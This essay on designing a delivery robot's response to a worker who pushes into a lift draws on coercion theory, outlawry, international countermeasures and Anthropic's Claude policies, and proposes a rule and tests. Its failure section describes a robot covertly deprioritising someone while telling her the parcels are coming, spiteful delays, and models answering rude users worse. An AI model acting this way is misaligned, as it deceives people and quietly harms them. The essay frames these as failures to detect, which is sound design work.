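The consequentialist is right to object when the losses are unequal, since a broken wrist is far worse than a short wait. But deterrence alone gives no reason to stop at short waits. *Punishment and Crime* discusses a threat to disembowel people for parking offences. Drivers think about consequences when they park, much more than people do when they attack their families in a rage, so the threat would deter almost everyone while doing little harm. According to the essay, a "hard-bitten utilitarian" would not be worried by this. Pushing into a lift is the same kind of calculated offence.

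A more cautious utilitarian could answer that sensors make mistakes, so severe penalties would sometimes fall on innocent people. That is true, but it makes the acceptable severity of a penalty depend on the error rate, so the owner could justify treating Dana more harshly by buying a more accurate camera.

### Warnings, offers and threats

A designer who chooses withdrawal still has to announce it, and the announcement may be a threat. Most philosophers who write about coercion start from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom* lists Nozick's conditions. To coerce someone out of doing something, you must threaten to act if she does it, the threat must make doing it substantially less attractive, and you must make the threat for that purpose.

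A proposal is a threat, for Nozick, if it makes the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the normal course of events. Consider what the robot might announce:

- It tells Dana that if she takes this lift, it will take the next one because its parcels are late. It would do that whether or not the news influenced her, so this is a warning.
- It tells a new courier, to whom it has never yielded, that it will start yielding if he takes turns. If he declines, he has refused an offer and is no worse off than before.
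- It has yielded to Dana every morning for a year, and tells her that it will stop if she pushes in again. It says so to influence her, and the result would be worse than she expects. This looks like a threat.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline because a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) describes Frankfurt's alternative, the "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's own contribution before making the comparison. Without the robot, nobody would yield its turn to Dana, so ending the courtesy is only a poorer offer. Holding the lift is still a threat, because the lift would have come without the robot. But this baseline has a weakness. Nobody else would have warned Dana about the pit, so a robot that made its warnings conditional on good behaviour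 would also count as making an offer.

What a person is entitled to can differ from what she expects. Nozick described a slave-owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but the slave is entitled not to be beaten at all, so Nozick counts it as a threat. He also described a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands a disagreeable task as well. The supplier never owed the addict drugs, yet Nozick counts this as a threat too, because of what the addict normally expects. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers* points out that Nozick switches between these two baselines. He suggested using whichever one the person receiving the proposal prefers.

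That is a cautious rule for a designer. The robot has yielded to Dana for a year, so her expectation that it will continue counts, and its announcement is a threat, though a mild one that it may be entitled to make. If the company had said from the first day that the robot yields only to people who take turns, she would never have expected more, and the same words would describe the terms of an offer. But notice can't change what she was entitled to from the start, so the robot may not offer to leave her boxes alone in exchange for her cooperation.

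These accounts explain coercion in terms of what happens to the person coerced. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls them "coercee-focused" and contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. In the lift case, the coercer's position matters too. A robot that controls the only way up can put a good deal of pressure on people with a proposal that would be trivial if it controlled just one of several lifts.

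### Outlawry

Outlawry in medieval England was a withdrawal much harsher than most imposed costs. *Outlaws and outlawry in medieval and early modern England*, from The National Archives, explains that an official order put an outlaw outside the protection of the law. In the early period, according to the encyclopedia entry *outlawry* (2018), anybody could kill him without being punished. The king also took his property, which was an imposed cost, but the loss of legal protection was the deadly part. Nearly anyone would have preferred an imposed cost such as a fine or a month in gaol.

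The order ended a service, and it also meant that every neighbour with a grudge knew the law would not punish an attack. A robot could do something similar on a small scale by telling the whole building that Dana no longer counts.

Outlawry also expanded beyond the violent or dangerous people it was first used against. By the twelfth century courts were using it to make defendants submit to their authority, and by the late medieval period it covered civil cases as well, mostly debts. A sheriff who couldn't find the defendant had to call for him at five successive county courts before he could be declared an outlaw, and an outlaw could later appear in person and plead an error or a pardon. The law therefore gave defendants notice and a way to reverse the outlawry, but what an outlaw lost was still out of proportion to an unpaid debt.

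### What a person keeps

The reasons outlawry was so harsh also apply to much smaller withdrawals of consideration. They suggest a floor, which is the treatment a person keeps no matter what she has done.

Danger to life sets the clearest limit on what defection can justify. EBSCO describes an outlaw's loss of legal protection as more serious than his loss of property, because anyone could lawfully hunt him down and kill him. Death would be out of proportion to any number of stolen turns at a lift, so the robot must keep warning Dana about open pits and fires. It should also warn her about risks of serious injury, because it can't know whether a fall will break her wrist or her neck.

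A person's dependence on the robot is another reason to limit what it withdraws. If it stopped holding the doors for the man on crutches, he would lose far more than he gained by pushing in, and he may have turned down other help because the robot was there. The robot can stop doing him small favours, but it should keep holding the doors at least until somebody else can.

A withdrawal is also worse when nobody else provides what it takes away. An outlaw who lost the king's protection could not get it from another king. If a café refuses to serve a rude customer, he can go to another café, but a colleague in a wheelchair has no substitute for the only lift. Likewise, when only the robot's sensors can see round the corner to the loading dock, Dana gets no warning if the robot stays silent.

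Harm to bystanders also matters. An outlaw's family presumably suffered when the sheriff seized his goods. If Dana slips while pushing a loaded trolley, it may hit someone else. The robot can refuse her a turn without affecting anyone else, but switching off a light would leave others in the dark too.

Human rights may have exceptions, so defining the floor as human rights would not settle what nobody can lose. Miller (2012), in *Are Human Rights Conditional*, notes that official documents allow exceptions without explaining them, and that philosophers who defend the rights seldom say when restricting them is justified. In the dispute over prisoners' votes, both sides seem to accept that a person can forfeit the right to vote by committing a sufficiently serious crime. A designer can rely more safely on the facts of the case. Dana's offence is small, the robot may have misjudged her, a warning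 takes a second, and nobody can undo a serious fall.

A guaranteed floor makes defecting less risky, since Dana can push in without losing the warnings. But defecting doesn't let her exploit the floor for anything extra, because people who take turns get the warnings too.

### How states respond to a breach

States often have no court that can compel another state to keep its word, so international law has rules for what an injured state may do for itself. The UN's International Law Commission set them out in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures* separates two kinds of response. Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as limiting diplomatic contacts or ending voluntary aid. A countermeasure breaks an obligation to the other state and is lawful only as a response to that state's own wrongful act.

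This distinction depends on what the other side is owed, not on whether the response is an action. In 1982 the Netherlands suspended its aid to Suriname after the military government there cracked down on the opposition. The Dutch only stopped paying, but they needed a legal justification because a treaty entitled Suriname to the money. They argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Similarly, if a tenant's lease promises that the robot will bring parcels up early, stopping would withhold something the tenant is owed.

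Articles 49 to 53 attach conditions to countermeasures, and most of them translate easily:

| Condition on the injured state | Equivalent for the robot |
|---|---|
| First demand that the other state comply, announce the decision and offer to negotiate | Tell Dana what she did and what will follow, and let her answer |
| Aim to bring the other state back into compliance, not to punish it | Respond only to get her to take turns |
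| Act only against the responsible state | Don't make her colleagues wait |
| Choose reversible measures as far as possible | Suspend a booking, and never break a box |
| Keep the response commensurate with the injury, the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question | Allow minutes for minutes, but not an injury |
| Use no force, and respect fundamental human rights and channels for settling disputes | Keep the floor, and keep listening to complaints |
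| Stop once the other state has complied | Stop once she has made up the turns |

The hard part is judging whether a response is proportionate. In one dispute, France refused to let an American airline change to a different size of aircraft in London, and the United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles. According to the United Nations text of the commentary, the tribunal accepted the suspension, even though it was economically more severe than France's refusal, because a question of principle was at stake as well as money. An owner who cares about principle could use the same reasoning to justify a lot of lift-holding.

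A later case, which is closer to the lift example, was decided the other way. Hungary had wrongly abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource and deprived Hungary of its fair share. A robot that keeps the lift on another floor also takes control of a shared resource.

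If a state takes a countermeasure when no wrongful act has occurred, the countermeasure is itself a wrong for which the state may have to answer. The robot's owner should likewise make amends to people it has wrongly accused. States also find ways around the safeguards, and can treat the required procedure as forfeited along with the protection. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights at once, although its agreement with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, and said that President Milosevic had "forfeited the right" to insist on the notice.

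The articles leave open whether a state that has not been injured may take countermeasures, because there was too little state practice to settle the question. That is a reason to be cautious about letting robots in other buildings join in against Dana.

The articles place no limits on retorsion, so under them a state can end voluntary food aid without notice, whatever the consequences. If a designer copied them directly, the robot could stop warning Dana whenever the warnings were voluntary. The floor and the duty to give notice therefore have to cover withdrawals too.

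States also resort to countermeasures because they often have no one to appeal to. Under article 52, they must suspend countermeasures once the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, provided the other side cooperates in good faith. An office building already has a manager, so if withdrawal doesn't stop Dana, the robot can report her, and the manager can hear her side and suspend her priority booking for a morning. The suspension still imposes a cost, but the manager can ask about the medicine before deciding on it.

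## How to write and test the rule for a deployed system

Somebody has to write the rule that the robot will apply to Dana and that the manager will use to check the robot. Anthropic has already written similar rules for its Claude models, which also deal with people who behave badly. Those rules are about conversations, but many of them would also apply to a lift.

### Limits on help in Claude's constitution

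*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from its models, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It distinguishes operators, the businesses that build services on Claude, from users, the people who talk to Claude through those services. An operator can narrow what Claude does without giving a reason. For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, Claude should assume that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and should tell customers that it can't discuss the subject. But an operator may not use Claude to "actively work against the very users it's interacting with".

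This is close to the line between withdrawing help and imposing a cost, except that Anthropic also forbids some silences. Claude shouldn't obey an operator who wants it to withhold information in ways that damage users' interests, or to keep users from getting help they urgently need. A robot that followed the same rule could stop yielding to Dana but would still have to warn her about an open pit, and nobody would first have to decide whether its silence counts as harm.

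Users also keep certain protections by default, whatever the operator wants. Claude tells them what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. When a life is at risk, it gives basic safety information or refers them to emergency services. It doesn't demean them, deceive them in harmful ways, help anyone act illegally against them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It also doesn't manipulate them against their own interests, and Anthropic's examples of manipulation include threats and false urgency. So if the robot has to tell Dana that it will stop yielding, it should say so plainly, without threatening or rushing her.

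The robot, though, works for the building's owner and the people expecting parcels. Dana isn't really its user and just happens to need the same lift. Anthropic calls the people Claude acts for its "principals", and asks Claude to still care about everyone else's wellbeing. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. During a withdrawal, a robot should behave in roughly the same way, looking after its own parcels while staying decent to Dana.

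Anthropic says Claude should be courteous to other AI agents if they are courteous too, and can treat them with suspicion if they prove hostile. So if another firm's robot kept barging into the lift, Dana's robot could stop yielding to it more readily than it would with a person, although it should still consider the people whose parcels the other robot was carrying.

*Claude's Constitution* also asks Claude to be open about not helping. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it may not hand over deliberately poor work while implying that this is its best. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", in which a single deception can damage trust in every later conversation. The office robot deals with fewer people, but Dana's colleagues talk to one another,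 so deceiving one person could still make others distrust it.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, partly because training a model on a narrow rule can change its character more broadly. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping them. A model trained to count Dana's offences might likewise start keeping score in everything else it does. Askell and Carlsmith do accept firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate it.

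All three conditions apply here. A missed warning can lead to a broken wrist, models treat defectors inconsistently, and people can persuade a robot to drop a withdrawal, just as they can persuade a shopkeeper to give away a tungsten cube. It seems safest to put the trigger, the end date and the floor in ordinary code, and let a language model choose only the robot's words.

### When Claude ends a conversation

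In August 2025, Anthropic also built withdrawal into its consumer chat apps by letting two models end conversations (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). It did this mainly as part of its research on AI welfare. Anthropic remains unsure whether its models have any moral status, but in tests Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harmful tasks, apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations when it could. Letting the model leave was a precaution with little downside, in case its welfare mattered.

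Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The user can't send more messages in the ended conversation, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message in the old one and continue from there. The user's other conversations are unaffected.

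Claude's ability to end a conversation is a well-designed way to withdraw consideration. It has a narrow trigger, preserves a minimum of consideration, is visible to the user, and takes away only the conversation with the model. It is a very weak deterrent, because someone who wants to keep insulting Claude can open another chat in a few seconds. That isn't a flaw, since Anthropic built the feature to protect the model. But an engineer who copied it for the lift robot would get little deterrence, because the robot would refuse to yield to Dana only until she walked away and came back.

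On 8 October 2026 the company went further and banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing remain allowed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that ending the conversation is still the main response in the Claude app and Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

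It is less clear what else an abusive user risks. Sood (2026) noticed in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new wording doesn't mention bans. But Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn anyone it suspects of a violation, or to limit, suspend or end their access. Losing an account would deter people much more than losing a chat. It would also be a harsher response for subscribers, who have paid for the service.

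Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether either step has reduced abuse. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic has published no figures on how often its models end conversations, so outsiders cannot check even its assurance that the vast majority of users will never notice. The robot's operator can avoid this problem by keeping these counts from the first day.

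### A rule for the lift

The building could adopt the following rule, which covers only the robot's practice of giving up its turn. The numbers are examples that a designer should replace with measured ones.

1. The robot flags a ride if it has already let two rides go, has asked aloud to take the next one, and someone who could have waited goes in ahead of it anyway.
2. Three flags against the same person within five working days open a case. The badge reader and the camera must agree on who it was, and the manager must watch the three clips and confirm them the same day.
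3. The robot then stops giving that person its turn. Whoever reaches the lift first goes first.
4. Everything else stays. The robot warns the person about hazards, leaves its lights on, keeps out of the loading bay, delivers parcels at the usual speed, and holds the doors for anyone who needs them held.
5. Before the change takes effect, the person gets a private message that gives the dates of the three rides, what will change, what won't, when it ends and how to object.
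6. The robot starts yielding again after six working days, without anyone having to switch anything back on.
7. It starts sooner if the person lets it go first six times.
8. The person can object to the manager at any point, and the robot yields as usual until the manager has answered. Nobody, including the manager, can use this rule to remove anything in clause 4.

The spoken request in clause 1 helps distinguish defection from inattention. If Dana can't see the robot over her boxes, she can still hear it. But she may be wearing headphones, which is one reason a single flag should never be enough.

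Base rates are another. Suppose 200 people each meet the robot at the lift once a day, and ten of them push in every time. The robot catches 90% of the times someone pushes in and wrongly flags 5% of honest rides. Those sound like respectable sensors, but each day they produce about 9 correct flags and 9.5 false ones, so a rule that acted on one flag would punish more innocent people than guilty ones. The picture changes when the robot waits for more flags in the same five days:

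| Flags needed in five days | Regular offenders caught | Honest people wrongly caught per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 10 | 43 |
| 2 | All 10 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

If the robot opened a case after three flags, it would wrongly open one against somebody about once a month. Dana could still push in twice a week indefinitely without facing a case, but that is tolerable for a rule about lifts.

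The table assumes that mistakes are independent, but some won't be. If the camera misreads the movements of a colleague in a wheelchair, it will probably misread them every morning, so three flags against him are little better evidence than one. The manager therefore has to see the clips before the withdrawal starts, when a minute of attention can prevent a mistaken withdrawal. With the sensors above, the manager would watch about ten sets of clips in the first week, and fewer afterwards if the rule works.

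On the earlier figures of three minutes gained or lost and a 90% chance of meeting again, the robot must withdraw its courtesy for at least six days to outweigh what Dana gains from three detected mornings of pushing in. If the manager takes a day longer to confirm a case, Dana gets another morning and the minimum rises to nine days. Letting the robot go first six times under clause 7 takes about as many minutes from her as six days without its courtesy, but she can do it all in one busy morning.

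The message in clause 5 is private because telling the whole building would invite others to join in. Onlookers who haven't seen the message may think the robot is rude when it goes ahead of Dana. The building should therefore publish the general rule, and the robot should say the same polite sentence to everybody whenever it takes its turn.

People will also tell the robot things it can't check. Anthropic advises Claude to be warier of unverified instructions that unlock something than of those that ask for more caution, and the robot can apply the same asymmetry at a lift. If Dana says she is carrying medicine, the robot should believe her, let her go and not flag the ride, because a lie would delay the parcels by only a few minutes. If somebody says the manager wants Dana's warnings switched off, the robot should ignore the claim. If someone claims an emergency every morning, the manager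 should deal with it.

An office that ran its robot on Claude would also have to read Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which adds controls for cases where the model takes physical actions on its own.

### How the rule can fail

A robot can break this rule covertly. For example, it may keep delivering Dana's parcels but leave them until last, while telling her they are on their way. She would get no notice and have nothing definite to object to. Someone could detect the withdrawal by comparing her delivery times with those of colleagues on the same floor, before and after her case opened.

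A language model could also give worse help even if nobody wrote that into a rule, because a user's tone can affect its answers. EconoTimes describes two studies that found opposite effects. In 2024, Ziqi Yin and colleagues found that impolite prompts often lowered performance on tasks in English, Chinese and Japanese. In 2025, Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar gave ChatGPT-4o a 50-question test ten times in each tone, and it averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite, a difference of two questions. Both results concern older models, so a designer should send the current model the same requests in both tones and have someone grade the answers without knowing which tone was used.

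In December 2026, NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reported that chatbots are less likely to fix a complaint if it contains profanity, citing a study by Searchable.com. This doesn't establish that models quietly punish rude people, because the same study found that people are most abusive when a chatbot hasn't done what they asked. The hardest problems would then attract the most swearing and the fewest fixes, even if the model ignored the swearing.

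Missing safety warnings are harder to notice than late parcels, because people don't complain about a warning they never heard. The robot should log every hazard it detects, everyone who approached the hazard, and whether and when it warned them. If the log shows that the robot warned Dana less often than her colleagues, or even a second later, that is a failure whether or not she slips.

If withdrawal slides into indifference, the first sign will probably be that the robot drives closer to Dana's boxes. It will start cutting the corner of her bay long before it breaks anything, so the average gap between its wheels and her bay is a better alarm than the number of crushed boxes. Spite appears in the logs as actions that delay Dana and take up the robot's own time for no gain, such as calling the lift with nothing to deliver or waiting on another floor while she stands at the doors. One such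 event deserves an investigation, though the cause may be a fault in the scheduling software.

Successful objections are the obvious sign of mistaken identity, but people who feel wronged may take the stairs instead of objecting, so the manager should also ask somebody else to review a sample of cases in which nobody objected. If the errors cluster among people with tall loads, wheelchairs or borrowed badges, the sensors need fixing, and the rule should stop applying to those people in the meantime.

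If the robot refuses to yield to Dana, a colleague who arrives with her has to wait too. The robot should therefore yield to any group that includes someone who hasn't defected. Dana can exploit this by arriving with other people, but then she at least shares the ride with them.

### Tests and what counts as passing

The tests should run the complete system through whole mornings, first in simulation and then with volunteers in the building. Asking the robot's model how it would treat Dana isn't a test, because a model's answer to one question can differ from how it behaves over a week.

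The main test simulates the same morning three times: with the robot withdrawn from Dana, with a robot that queues like anyone else, and with no robot. Dana's safety and belongings should be no worse off in the first run than in the third. If she waits noticeably longer in the first run than in the second, the response has become an imposed cost, even if the code labels it withdrawal. Dana may have come to rely on the robot's warnings, but simulated people won't have, so the test should include a run in which she never looks at the floor.

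Other failures need scenes of their own:

| Scenario | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| A volunteer with Dana's badge walks towards a mock hazard, 300 times | 300 warnings, on average as early as for other staff |
| Dana's boxes block the robot's shortest route | No contact, and the same clearance as at other bays |
| Dana waits at the doors while the robot has nothing to deliver | It neither calls nor holds the lift |
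| A colleague borrows Dana's badge | The colleague loses no turns |
| Dana arrives with a colleague in a wheelchair | The robot yields to both |
| Dana claims an emergency | The robot yields and doesn't flag the ride |
| The network fails on the last day of a withdrawal | The robot yields to her the next morning |
| A maintainer tries to turn off her warnings under this rule | The software refuses and tells the manager |

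The first scenario needs so many repetitions because a short run of successes proves little. By a standard rule of thumb, a system that never fails in n independent trials has a true failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 1% after 300 warnings without a miss, but 15% after only 20. One miss in a hundred is still too many beside an open pit, which should have a guard rail anyway. Simulation can add thousands of trials, but only for hazards that somebody thought to simulate.

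After that, the robot can spend a few weeks in the building recording whom it would have withdrawn from while still yielding to everyone. This measures the error rates the rule depends on. If people check 400 honest rides by hand and find that the robot flagged 5% of them, the true rate probably lies between 3% and 7%. At 7%, the robot would open a false case more than twice a month instead of once.

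The last test is whether the rule deters anybody. A company with several buildings could switch it on in half of them, chosen at random, and compare how often people push in per hundred rides for which the robot was waiting. It should also count how many rides people take, because Dana would stop pushing in whether she had started waiting her turn or had switched to the stairs. If pushing in doesn't fall, the owner may try a longer withdrawal or a booking system. If the robot fails even once to give a real warning to someone it has withdrawn from, it should go back to yielding to everybody until an engineer has found out why.
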